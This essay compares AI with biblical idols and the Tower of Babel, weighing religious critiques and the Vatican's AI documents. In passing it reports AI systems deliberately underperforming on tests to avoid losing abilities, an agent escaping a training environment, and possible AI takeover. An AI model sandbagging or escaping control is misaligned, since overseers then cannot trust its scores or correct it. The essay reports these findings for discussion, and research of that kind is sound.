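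Elrod says only that he opposes a "religious embrace" of AGI, so he needs some way to tell when an embrace is religious. Great ambition is not enough to make it so. Hoping to end every disease is more ambitious than hoping to end one, but nobody thinks the people who planned the elimination of smallpox were idolaters for aiming so high. Believing that only AGI could save humanity, or that its arrival would justify any harm done on the way, would be better evidence. The remarks Elrod collected do not go that far, except perhaps Kurzweil's hope of defeating death.

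Executives may not mean what they say, since they have to raise enormous sums and investors are more likely to fund a glorious future than a somewhat better search engine. But a sales pitch can also be religious, if the columnist Colton Bernasol is right. In The Christian Century's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, he describes a seminary lecture where an audience member said that with AI everybody could become a manager. Bernasol heard in this an "intimate fusion of religion, technology, and capitalism", and he recalls the sociologist Max Weber's argument that capitalism grew out of Puritan habits of mind.

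But if Son talks about the happiness of humanity only because doing so raises the value of his company, then any idol he has is money, and his example would not support Elrod's claim that people look to AGI itself for deliverance.

Elrod also generalizes quickly from a few famous men to "we", meaning modern people. These men's speeches are weak evidence of what engineers at their companies hope for, and even weaker evidence about students who use chatbots for homework.

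### Builders who fear what they build

On 30 November 2026, two of the executives whom Elrod had quoted called for limits on what they were building. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to make the model better aligned and harder to steal, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

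The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want each company to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each new level. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had already paused the training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. The two wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

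They also worry about machines that work as intended. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People who trusted AGI to rescue them from every trouble would be unlikely to write this.

A defender of Elrod can reply that people often fear their idols and serve them anyway. In Maimonides' history of idolatry, the false prophets told people that the image could harm as well as help them, which gave them another reason to bow. The events of that November offer some support for this reply. In the same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",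 partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get there first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and generally favours more caution, finds it frustrating that Amodei still opens by asserting that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The political scientist Dave Karpf had already made a secular version of the complaint in September. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. ABC News reported that the sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Whatever caused the rise, investors did not punish him for his caution. Karpf's explanation is self-interest,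 though, and a company can take dangerous risks for money without revering what it sells.

Amodei and Altman's fear of AI also differs from the fear Maimonides describes in idolaters. The idolaters honoured the image more because they were afraid of what it would do if they didn't. Amodei and Altman fear what AI might do if people fail to restrain it, so they propose tests and limits, much as engineers do for a boiler or a reactor.

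Elrod has an answer to this too, because he described the silicon calf as "a god humans can control". If idolaters want such a god, then a plan to keep superintelligence under human control while collecting its benefits looks like part of the idolatry. This answer protects his argument but creates a serious problem, because he could now count both reckless trust and careful restraint as signs of the same sin. A company could then show its innocence only by giving up the work, which Elrod does not ask for.

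A fairer test is whether AI companies would stop, as Luther's shoemaker puts down his awl when the work is finished. Amodei says that if he stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop", and Altman and Brockman have promised never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control. Neither company thinks it is in the situation its promise covers yet. The OpenAI proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obey it, so it is hard for outsiders to know when a company should stop.

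## Whether an idol can speak and act

Amodei and Altman are afraid of what their own companies are building. The biblical writers who mocked idols would have found this fear ridiculous, because their main complaint was that an idol does nothing. That complaint fits a wooden statue much better than it fits an AI system that answers questions, carries out plans and solves problems its makers could not.

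### The argument from helplessness

In Psalm 115, the neighbouring nations taunt Israel by asking "Where is their God?" The notes to USCCB's *Psalm 115* explain that the question implies God cannot help. The psalmist replies that God is in heaven and does as he pleases, while the other nations' gods are idols that people made from silver and gold. These idols have mouths, eyes, ears, noses, hands and feet, but they cannot speak, see, hear, smell, feel or walk. He warns that people who make idols or trust in them will become like them.

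USCCB's *Isaiah 44* describes how idols are made. A smith hammers until he is faint with hunger and thirst, which suggests that the god he is making has little power. A woodworker measures out a human figure with a compass and picks a tree. He burns half the wood to warm himself, bake bread and roast meat, then carves the rest into a god and prays to it, "Help me! You are my god!" The only difference between the firewood and the god is what the man decided to do with each. Isaiah thinks the man would notice this if he thought about it, but he never asks whether the thing in his hand is a fraud.

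In USCCB's *Jeremiah 10*, Jeremiah compares idols to a scarecrow in a cucumber field. Craftsmen have to nail the idols in place so they don't fall over, and people have to carry them because they cannot walk. He therefore tells the Israelites, "Do not fear them, they can do no harm," and adds that they can do no good either.

Together, these passages argue that an idol has only the powers of the wood or metal a craftsman made it from, so it cannot hear a prayer or rescue anyone. People are therefore foolish to worship idols and have no need to fear them. The biblical writers had other reasons for refusing to worship idols, above all loyalty to the God who made heaven and earth, but the only reason Jeremiah gives for not fearing idols is that they are helpless.

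Some people in the ancient world thought idols worked. My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 55* quotes a Talmudic story in which a man named Zunin tells Rabbi Akiva that they both know there is nothing in idol worship, yet people go to the idols with broken limbs and come back whole. OU Torah's *Avodah Zarah* summarizes Akiva's reply, a parable about a man with whom everyone in town leaves valuables. They all trust him without witnesses, except for one customer who always brings them. When this customer forgets to bring witnesses one day, the man's wife suggests keeping his deposit, but the man refuses to ruin his good name just because a customer behaved like a fool. In the same way, Akiva says, every affliction has sworn to leave the patient at a fixed time, and it keeps its oath even if the patient is in a pagan temple that day.

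On Akiva's account, people credit the idol with a recovery that would have happened anyway. This is a good explanation of many miracle cures. A doctor could test it by comparing the patients who went to the temple with similar patients who stayed at home.

### A made thing that answers

AI systems have passed tests that they could not have passed by coincidence. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve computer programs, had found a quicker way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers. It needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. According to DeepMind, this was the first improvement on Strassen's method for such grids. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra.

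Isaiah sets a test for would-be gods a few lines before he describes the woodworker: "Let them foretell to us the things to come." In its notes, the USCCB calls prediction and fulfilment "the hallmarks of true divinity". AI systems now predict some things better than older methods do. In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported tests of a new cyclone model on storms from the previous two years. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average about 140 kilometres closer to the actual position than those of the leading European physics-based model.

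Isaiah was asking for more than good forecasts, though. His God announces events and then brings them about, while the DeepMind model can predict a hurricane's path but not change it. In chapter 44, God names Cyrus, the Persian king, as the man who will have Jerusalem rebuilt, and in USCCB's *Chapter 46* he says of his plan, "Yes, I have spoken, I will accomplish it."

Isaiah 46 also mocks two Babylonian gods, Bel and Nebo, because their worshippers have to carry them, whereas the God of Israel carries his people. This criticism, too, is beginning to fit machines less well. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that carry paying passengers in several American cities. These taxis are far from omnipotent, but they move by themselves, unlike a statue that has to be nailed down.

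### Whose voice it is

A defender of the old argument can reply that the machine's power belongs to the people behind it. A story in USCCB's *Daniel 14*, a chapter included only in Catholic and Orthodox Bibles, illustrates this. The Babylonians provide an idol of Bel with flour, wine and forty sheep every day, and the king takes the empty table each morning as proof that Bel is alive. Daniel tells him the idol is clay inside and bronze outside. He has ashes scattered over the temple floor before the king seals the door, and the next morning the floor is covered in footprints. Seventy priests, with their wives and children, have been coming in through a secret entrance under the table and eating the offerings.

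Howland (2023) likewise writes in an essay for UnHerd that today's most seductive idols talk back, but only in the "ventriloquised voice of human beings". In his view, AI repeats what it has taken from shallow digital content, within limits that programmers set.

Howland is right that the words come from people, since developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. But a ventriloquist knows what the dummy will say, whereas DeepMind's researchers could not have given AlphaEvolve its method, because they did not know it themselves. Howland was writing in April 2023, when it was still news that an AI model had done well in a bar exam, and his description is now badly out of date.

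*"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest* (Nadin, 2017), which takes Isaiah's block of wood as a motto, argues that digital computers can at most mimic the creative side of life. This older claim has held up less well. Nadin wrote that people do not prove theorems the way a machine would. He may be right about how people do it, but a method that is both new and correct is a discovery, so it makes little sense to call it an imitation.

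A system can also learn from people and still do better than any of them. If a hundred chess players each make different mistakes, a program that learns from all of them can avoid many of those mistakes. One machine-learning paper uses the word "transcendence" for this. Chancey, in *AI Is Impressive. But It's Not Transcendent* (2026), an article for The Gospel Coalition, objects to the religious word but doesn't dispute the result.

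Howland thinks the golden calf had to be silent because the Israelites wanted a god who would excuse their self-indulgence, and a speaking god might have forbidden it. A talking machine could also refuse to excuse people, but its makers can train it to please them. A machine that had learned to flatter people would excuse them more persuasively than a silent calf could. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate.

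Howland also offers a way to update the psalmist's warning that idolaters become like their idols. Chancey takes the warning to mean that people who worship a mute idol become spiritually mute, unable to see or speak the truth. This reading doesn't easily fit an idol that can talk. Howland worries that human abilities waste away when people stop using them, so those who let a machine think for them will lose the habit of thinking. On this version of the warning, an idol becomes more dangerous to its worshippers as it becomes more intelligent.

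### Why a powerful idol is still an idol

After Bel's priests are dead, the king shows Daniel a large serpent or dragon that the Babylonians also revere. "You cannot deny that this is a living god," he says, "so worship it." Daniel doesn't deny that the dragon is alive. He says he worships the Lord, and asks permission to kill the animal without a sword or club. He then feeds it cakes of pitch, fat and hair until it bursts.

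Nobody had made the dragon, so it was not the kind of idol Isaiah mocks. But Daniel's answer to the king shows that the refusal to worship idols never depended entirely on their helplessness. He had told the king earlier that he worshipped only the God "who made heaven and earth". The dragon did not meet that standard even though it could eat, and an AI system would not meet it by proving theorems.

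Wisdom, another book in the Catholic and Orthodox Bibles, makes the same distinction at more length. USCCB's *Wisdom 13* discusses people who took fire, wind or the stars for gods. It admits that these things have "might and energy", and says that anyone impressed by them should have realized how much more powerful their maker must be. It blames these people less than those who pray to a carving, since they were at least looking for God and what they saw was beautiful. It says of the carving's owner that "for life he entreats the dead".

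AI fits awkwardly into this scheme because it belongs in both of his groups. It has real power, like the wind, and people made it, like the carving. Someone who worshipped it for what it could do would have a better excuse than the woodworker, but would still be bowing to something made by human hands, which this writer condemns most severely.

Chancey asks whether Isaiah's idol would be any less an idol if it could talk, see and reason. He answers "clearly, unequivocally no", because "capability isn't the same as nature". In his view, the trouble with an idol was always that it was a created thing receiving what people owed to its creator, and a more capable idol is merely more seductive.

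This is a sound defence of the ban on worship, but it holds whatever a machine can do, so people can't learn anything about the machine from it. Chancey's reason for not worshipping a superintelligence applies equally to a toaster, and a person deciding how closely to guard either of them would need other information.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, takes a similar view. Paragraph 105 quotes the psalmist's ridicule of idols that have mouths but do not speak, then concedes that AI can "speak", or "at least gives the illusion of doing so". For that reason, the Vatican thinks AI may prove even more seductive than traditional idols. This seems right, because a lonely or frightened person is more likely to confide in something that replies.

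The Vatican hedges about speech because it holds that AI performs tasks but does not think. In a footnote, it adds that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature". No new ability could count against this view, since the Vatican would classify it as another function. Whether the view is correct is a question for philosophers, and believers may well be satisfied with it. It would not satisfy a bank's security staff, because a program that breaks into accounts and empties them does the same damage whether or not it thinks.

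The golden calf in the Qur'an only lows, but a legend in the Talmud describes one that speaks. The legend concerns Gehazi, the servant of the prophet Elisha, and one of Jeroboam's golden calves. In Brand's translation, in *Pt2 Elisha Narratives in II Kings 2-8*, some rabbis said that Gehazi used a magnet to make the calf hover in the air. Others said that he engraved God's name on its mouth, and that it then recited the first two commandments, including the one against having other gods. Sefaria's version adds that this led the people to worship the calf "even more devoutly than before". They were so impressed to hear it speak that they paid no attention to the words. The legend is fiction, and psychologists could test whether modern users behave any better, but it suggests that developers should not rely too heavily on a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine.

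In its next paragraph, the Vatican quotes a different argument, from the Book of Wisdom. USCCB's *Wisdom 15* says that the man who makes an idol is mortal and lives on "borrowed breath", but "he is better than the things he worships" because he is alive and they never have been. This argument against worshipping a machine works as long as the machine is not alive. If somebody built a conscious one, the argument would lose its main premise, although *Wisdom 15* says this could never happen, since "no one is able to fashion a god like himself". Daniel's argument would be unaffected, because his dragon was already alive.

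The argument from Wisdom gives no reason to feel safe, because a fire can kill a person even if the person is worth more. Wisdom also lists fire among the mighty things that people mistook for gods, so its writer knew that a lifeless thing could have power.

### From "made" to "harmless"

Jeremiah's advice not to fear idols is harder to defend than the ban on worshipping them, because it depends on the assumption that a thing people have made can do only what they made it do, and so cannot hurt them. Jews and Christians who believed that images could act did not give this advice.

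In USCCB's *Revelation 13*, a beast that speaks like a dragon tells the people of the earth to make an image of another beast, then breathes life into the image. The image can now speak and have anyone who refuses to worship it put to death. The Vatican refers to this verse in its sentence about AI's apparent speech but doesn't explain how it interprets the verse.

The USCCB's notes connect the two beasts with the Roman empire and its emperors, especially Domitian, who insisted on being worshipped as a god. On this reading, the image is an instrument of the state. It has only the breath the beast gave it, and it kills the beast's enemies. A dictator with an obedient AI system would fit this description well, but an AI takeover would not, because the machine would no longer serve anyone.

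Augustine, a North African bishop of the early fifth century, comes closer to the modern problem in *City of God*, where he replies to a text attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage. Hermes claims that just as God made the gods of heaven, human beings can make the gods who live in temples. He calls these statues "animated and full of sensation and spirit", and says they foretell the future, make people ill and cure them.

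Hermes also explains that the ancestors of the Egyptians could not make souls, so they called up the souls of demons or angels and joined them to the statues. He warns that such gods anger easily because men made them from two different natures. Augustine takes him to mean that the demon is the soul and the image is the body.

Augustine agrees that statues have no life or sensation, and quotes the line about eyes that do not see, but he accepts that something is acting through them. He says the worshippers have fallen into the company of "cunning demons", who do harm by handing out pretended benefits and sometimes by attacking people openly. So a god is not safe just because people made it. Augustine writes that "although man made gods, it did not follow" that their maker was not their captive. He can think of nothing more wretched than human beings "tyrannized over by the work of [their]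 own hands".

Augustine is also sure that these gods are not gods. He says that a man who worships something he made will sooner stop being a man than turn it into a god. He can therefore believe that the thing deserves no worship and also that it may well end up controlling the people who made it. The mockers of idols had no reason to combine these two opinions.

Augustine's explanation does not carry over to AI. A developer who trains a model does not summon a spirit, and the behaviour nobody planned comes from the training. Nadin quotes Elon Musk's 2014 remark that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon", which closely resembles the recipe in Hermes, but Musk meant it figuratively. Augustine also thinks that demons capture people chiefly through worship, so a person who stayed away from the temple would be fairly safe from captivity. An AI system that mismanaged a power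 grid would cut off people's electricity whether or not they worshipped it.

Augustine adds that demons can act only as far as God permits, but he also believed that God had permitted them to do a great deal of harm. A Christian who applied this belief to machines could not conclude from it that any particular machine is safe.

Tests of AI systems now provide evidence against Jeremiah's assumption that an idol cannot speak or act, and this evidence does not depend on demons. In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that some models would deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The group gave the models arithmetic problems and a document warning that developers would remove their mathematical ability if they scored high. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, then got more answers wrong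 than when the document gave them a reason to do well.

Nobody was harmed, and the researchers had written the document to make a low score attractive, but they had not told the models to get answers wrong. Isaiah's woodworker had no reason to suspect that his block of wood was withholding anything.

This is also a difficulty for the Vatican's account of the dangers. *Antiqua et Nova* says that the possibility of AI threatening humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but it calls misuse by malicious people the more immediate concern and describes AI as "an extension of human power", like any tool. Misuse may be the more urgent danger. But an AI that quietly does a worse job than its owner asked for is an unreliable extension of human power, and a person who thinks of AI only as a tool will be slow to look for this kind of failure.

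A believer can consistently say that AI is only a created thing and that nobody should worship it. Someone who adds that nobody should fear it, because it is only a created thing, reaches Jeremiah's conclusion about idols without the evidence he had. Jeremiah could see that the idols did not walk and that people had to nail them down. To give the same reassurance about an AI system, a developer would first have to find out what the system can do and what it tends to do when it has the chance. Tests alone may not settle this, because a system that can fail them on purpose may be more capable than its scores suggest.

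## Catholic teaching on self-worship and the Tower of Babel

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* compares AI with idols that cannot speak, but concludes that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. Sixteen months later, in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI that takes its main warning from the Tower of Babel rather than the golden calf. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and it carries more authority than *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved.

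### Worshipping humanity through a machine

*Antiqua et Nova* makes the charge of self-worship in paragraphs 104 to 107. The Vatican observes that people are ceding control of the world's resources to machines, and that some scientists and futurists expect AGI to bring unimaginable advances. It also says that some people turn to AI for meaning because society is drifting away from God. The Vatican believes that only God can satisfy the longing for meaning. It calls putting a human artifact in God's place idolatry, and cites the commandment against images and the making of the calf in Exodus 32.

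The Vatican calls AI "but a pale reflection of humanity", because people designed it, trained it on human writing, and keep it running through their labour. It concludes that those who worship AI are ultimately worshipping "humanity itself", which becomes "enslaved to its own work".

The Vatican's claim in *Antiqua et Nova* that people who worship AI are worshipping humanity doesn't follow from the fact that humans made AI. A villager who prays to a statue is not praying to its sculptor. A woman who asks a chatbot to cure her son thinks she is talking to something greater than any human being, and the Vatican says that such people perceive AI as an "Other". So the claim has to be about what she is relying on, whatever she believes it to be. If the chatbot's medical advice comes from what doctors have written, then she is trusting doctors without knowing it. The claim is harder to defend when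 a system finds something that no human knew, as AlphaEvolve did with its method of multiplying matrices. Earlier in the note, the Vatican accepts that AI can provide solutions its programmers did not foresee.

The charge of self-worship fits some of AI's makers better than its users. Masayoshi Son, who thinks he was born to bring about superintelligence, is easier to accuse of thinking too highly of himself than of worshipping a computer.

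It is less clear what the Vatican means by enslavement. The word could mean an AI takeover, but the writers the Vatican quotes a few paragraphs later describe something milder. The French novelist Georges Bernanos feared a growing number of people "accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give". The philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev thought it unworthy of people to transfer their responsibility to a machine, which is roughly what Aaron did when he said that the calf came out of the fire by itself. People enter this kind of slavery willingly and could leave it if they wanted to. In a takeover they could not leave, and even those who had never trusted the machine would lose their freedom.

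### Why the Vatican puts misuse first

*Antiqua et Nova* discusses the danger of human extinction separately, in its chapter on war. It begins with weapons that choose and strike targets without a human decision. The Vatican says it is "a small step" from machines that can kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that this is why some researchers speak of an existential risk to humanity. It connects this risk with the Second Vatican Council's call in 1965 for a new attitude to war. The Vatican still considers misuse more pressing, because past atrocities show what people do with power, while nobody can predict what AI will be able to do.

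History can reasonably show which danger is nearer, but it is a poor guide to how large the other one is, because nobody has ever lived with a machine cleverer than people. The Vatican also discusses extinction in terms of weapons, so it leaves out a system that runs something peaceful, such as a power grid, and has learned a slightly wrong goal.

The Vatican repeats Pope Francis's demand that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Such a ban would take a weapon away from tyrants and also limit the harm a malfunctioning system could do on its own.

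### Babel and Jerusalem

According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII set out the Church's teaching on industrial workers. Leo XIV evidently wants to do the same for AI, though he is writing much earlier in its development. When Leo XIII wrote in 1891, people could already see what industrial capitalism was like.

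*Magnifica Humanitas* opens with two building projects from the Hebrew Bible. In Genesis 11, everyone on earth speaks one language. The people settle on a plain, learn to bake bricks, and decide to build a city and a tower that reaches the sky. They want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God comes down to look, and says that if this is how they have begun, nothing they plan will be beyond them. He confuses their language so that they cannot understand each other, and scatters them over the earth. They stop building, and the city is called Babel.

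The other project is the repair of Jerusalem's walls in the Book of Nehemiah. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, hears that the walls are in ruins, prays, and asks the king for permission to rebuild them. Priests, goldsmiths and perfume makers each take a stretch of wall, and many work opposite their own houses. Hostile neighbours threaten them, so some stand guard with spears while others build. During the work, Nehemiah discovers that rich Jews have been seizing poor Jews' fields over debts, and he makes them give the land back.

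*Idols of the Valley*, a review in The New Atlantis by the American political writer Yuval Levin, quotes the encyclical's main passages about building Babel and rebuilding Jerusalem. Leo writes that Babel shows the limits of any effort that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency" and tries to reach heaven without God's blessing. He warns against a "Babel syndrome", in which people make an idol of profit and sacrifice the weak to it, impose a uniformity that wipes out differences, and pretend that one language, "even a digital one", can turn everything into data, including the mystery of the person. Leo says the main choice is between building Babel and rebuilding Jerusalem, rather than whether to accept technology.

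Some of this comes from Leo and not from Genesis, whose account of Babel doesn't mention profit or the weak. An early medieval Jewish work, *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, is closer to his version. In it, the builders weep when a brick falls from the tower but pay no attention when a man falls. Leo's complaint about uniformity has a better basis in Genesis, where the single language makes the project possible.

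Jerusalem's walls are a slightly odd model for what Leo calls "fraternal coexistence", because Nehemiah built them to keep enemies out and told his hostile neighbours they had no share in the city. But the way his people worked supports Leo's point. They divided the job among themselves, each family could see what the work was for, and Nehemiah stopped the rich from using the emergency to ruin the poor.

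Any AI company can say it is rebuilding Jerusalem. Amodei could say so with some sincerity, since he thinks AI will cure most major diseases. To judge the claim, an outsider would have to check the things that matter in Nehemiah's story, such as who takes part in the decisions and who ends up owning the property.

### What the encyclical says about AI

In paragraph 98, Leo describes AI as something people cultivate more than build. This describes model training well, but it fits poorly with both of his images. A mason knows why each stone is where it is, whereas a developer has to test a trained model to discover how it behaves, more like a farmer who has sown a seed that nobody has grown before. In a sentence that The New Atlantis quotes, Leo admits that everyone, including the designers, has "only a limited understanding" of how these systems work.

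In the next paragraph, Leo is much more confident about what the systems lack. He says they have no body, feel no joy or pain, do not grow through relationships, and have no conscience. They can imitate language and even sympathy, but "they do not understand what they produce". He describes what developers call learning as statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without inner growth. His argument depends on the view that understanding requires the emotional, social and spiritual life through which human beings become wise. By that standard, today's AI systems do not understand anything. But someone who takes understanding to mean only the ability to explain a proof and find the mistake in it could agree with everything Leo says about joy and pain and still think that a machine understands mathematics.

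Leo says that AI systems do not bear responsibility for consequences, so if a bank uses an AI model to refuse loans, someone at the bank still has to answer for the refusals.

Leo also warns about AI's effect on its users. The New Atlantis quotes three things he thinks they should watch for: how easily AI gives results, how objective it seems, and how well it simulates human conversation. He worries less that people will mistake a chatbot for a person than that they will "gradually lose the very desire" for human company. A lonely man who knows he is talking to a program could still stop calling his friends.

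In paragraph 107, Leo criticizes a form of alignment in which a few people decide the machines' values. Bengio and colleagues left open whose intentions should count, and Leo objects to letting the companies decide. A model that perfectly followed the wishes of one company's board could still be used for the domination he fears.

Wider consultation would not solve the other half of the problem, getting the chosen values into the machine. Even if a parliament had voted that the agent in the video game should collect the coin, the agent would still have gone to where the coin used to be.

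In paragraph 106, Leo says that AI development sometimes needs to slow down. Wysocki (2026) notes in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that he was discussing a pause long before the public argument about one began in September. That month, two Catholic specialists on AI told the reporter Gina Christian that the AI leaders' own calls for a slowdown were worth heeding (*Experts*, 2026).

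Compact's *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI* accuses the encyclical of "acquiescence to technological development" and says that it treats the arrival of AI as inevitable, at a time when most Americans are alarmed by the technology. Leo's statement that the choice is not between yes and no to technology partly supports this criticism. If superintelligence is a Tower of Babel, building it slowly is little better, and no one blamed Nehemiah's people for finishing their wall in only fifty-two days. A slower pace makes more sense if the work may be good but needs checking along the way, which seems to be Leo's view.

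Leo XIV's most quoted demand, in paragraph 110 of the encyclical, is to "disarm" AI. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he chose the word after talking to industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned him about autonomous weapons that people could no longer effectively govern. But he uses the word to cover more than weapons. Presenting the encyclical on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI must be freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", and compared it with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone. He therefore wants people to keep AI and use it for the common good.

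The comparison with nuclear energy helps to show that "disarming" leaves out harm that nobody intends. A power station that belongs to a peaceful government and serves every household can still melt down, and its engineers prevent this with methods that have little to do with anyone's wish to dominate. Similarly, the systems that worry Bengio and colleagues might do harm because nobody controls them, whereas an instrument of domination needs someone to use it.

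In paragraphs 115 to 128, Leo criticizes transhumanism and the related idea of posthumanism, whose followers expect technology to change people until they are no longer human in the present sense. An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova*, objects in a footnote that both movements treat the body as an obstacle, whereas the Church teaches that a person is a unity of body and soul and that the body shares in human dignity. The objection applies to views like Ray Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with AI and overcome death.

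An essayist for The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and public life, objects that AI would be transformative enough without any of this. The essayist thinks everyone sees the internet as just a tool, whereas AI could replace human agency. This seems right, since a model may take over a government clerk's job or an army's control of its weapons even if nobody involved wants to live forever.

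### How Babel differs from the calf

The builders of Babel are proud and want a great name. They have a plan, a new material and complete agreement among themselves. The Israelites at Sinai are frightened and without their leader, and they want something to follow. Genesis never mentions anyone praying at the tower, though many scholars connect it with the stepped temple towers of Babylonia.

Each image therefore applies to some people the other does not. A company whose staff regard AGI as only a machine may still be gathering more power than anyone should have, and Babel describes it better than the calf does. The woman who prays to a chatbot has no power or ambition, so the calf describes her and Babel does not. Jeroboam fits both images, because he put up his calves to keep his throne and his subjects then venerated them.

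*Antiqua et Nova* concludes that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. If so, the fault of worshipping the golden calf at Sinai becomes similar to the fault at Babel, where people wanted to make a name for themselves. The story of Babel also describes transhumanists much better than the story of the calf does. Those who hope to become godlike with the help of machines do not intend to bow to anything, and they resemble people trying to reach the sky by their own efforts.

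In the Babel story, God also takes human power seriously. He expects the builders to succeed, and he stops them before they finish the tower because of what they might do next. The golden calf, by contrast, could do nothing for the Israelites. The reasoning behind OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence is closer to the Babel story than to the story of the calf.

The story fits AI badly in another respect. The builders of Babel were too united, and God stopped them by making cooperation impossible. AI companies are already divided, and they say competition prevents them from slowing down alone. They would need more agreement to stop, so more division would make the problem worse. Leo seems to recognize this, since he offers Nehemiah, whose people talk to each other and work together, as the alternative to Babel.

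The images of self-worship and the Tower of Babel do not describe an AI takeover. In Genesis, God is concerned about what the builders will do, not about any danger from the tower itself.

### Levin's complaint about idolatry

Levin writes as a Jew who is friendly to Catholic social teaching. He says he finished the encyclical "immensely impressed with its author", but he also calls it a missed opportunity. In The New Atlantis, he counts only two references to idolatry in the encyclical, one in a phrase about the idolatry of profit and the other in advice "neither to demonize nor idolize" technological tools. Levin finds it "frankly staggering" that Leo can see no idol except profit in an age that "absolutely teems with golden calves".

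Levin's second complaint, which explains the first, is that Leo says at length what AI is not but never what it is. Levin thinks this is too confident from someone who admits that he cannot define his subject. He suggests that AI is above all a breakthrough in language. People used to translate their wishes into code before a computer could act on them, and now they can ask in English. Levin sees this as something like a reversal of God's decree at Babel. He asks whether people, with the language barriers gone, could make something as great as what God made in them, and whether it could be "a kind of God". He tends to think the question is silly, but says that the people who build these systems are increasingly asking it, and that Leo could have said more to them.

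Levin thinks idols have always attracted people by offering shortcuts. The God of the Bible asks people to live in a way that slowly forms the mind, heart and soul, while idols seem to offer the material benefits of such a life without the work. AI can offer the same kind of shortcut, for example when a student hands in an AI-written essay and learns nothing from it. Levin reads the warning in Psalm 115 that idolaters become like their idols in this light, saying that people who turn their tools into idols become "little more than tools" themselves.

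Leo's choice of profit as the idol can be defended. Luther thought money was the most common idol on earth, and Dave Karpf argued that its sale of shares kept Anthropic from slowing down sooner. Two Vatican departments had also addressed AI as an idol in a note only sixteen months earlier, so Leo had less need to do it again, although far more people will read an encyclical than a departmental note.

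Leo was writing for governments and companies as well as believers. A government minister with no religion can see what is wrong with a handful of firms deciding how everyone will live, and a charge of idolatry would give her no further reason to act. If the age really is full of golden calves, calling them idols does little to help her identify which are dangerous. Levin's argument about shortcuts has the same weakness. It explains how using AI that works perfectly can leave a person worse off, which is a real harm, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a system is likely to escape its owners' control.

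These replies don't fully answer the complaint. Suppose a man has begun to trust an AI system more than any human being because its answers keep turning out to be better. Leo tells him that the system does not understand what it produces. The man may accept this and go on trusting it, because his trust never depended on the machine having an inner life. To persuade him, Leo would have to explain why even a reliable machine should not have final authority over his life. That is a question about idolatry, and Levin is right that the encyclical says too little about it.

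### Leo's warnings in August and September 2026

Leo returned to AI repeatedly that summer. In late August, he told a group of Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new "form of domination" and warned of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). The Babel passages express the same concern about the powerful using a technology against the weak.

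On 28 August, Pope Leo XIV spoke to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences. *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) quotes him as saying that one of today's serious problems is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". He also asked whether humanity risks becoming the "victim of its own inventions". This resembles the enslavement described in *Antiqua et Nova*, but it does not involve worship. Leo's warning applies even to an official who lets a model decide disability claims and has never thought of it as a god.

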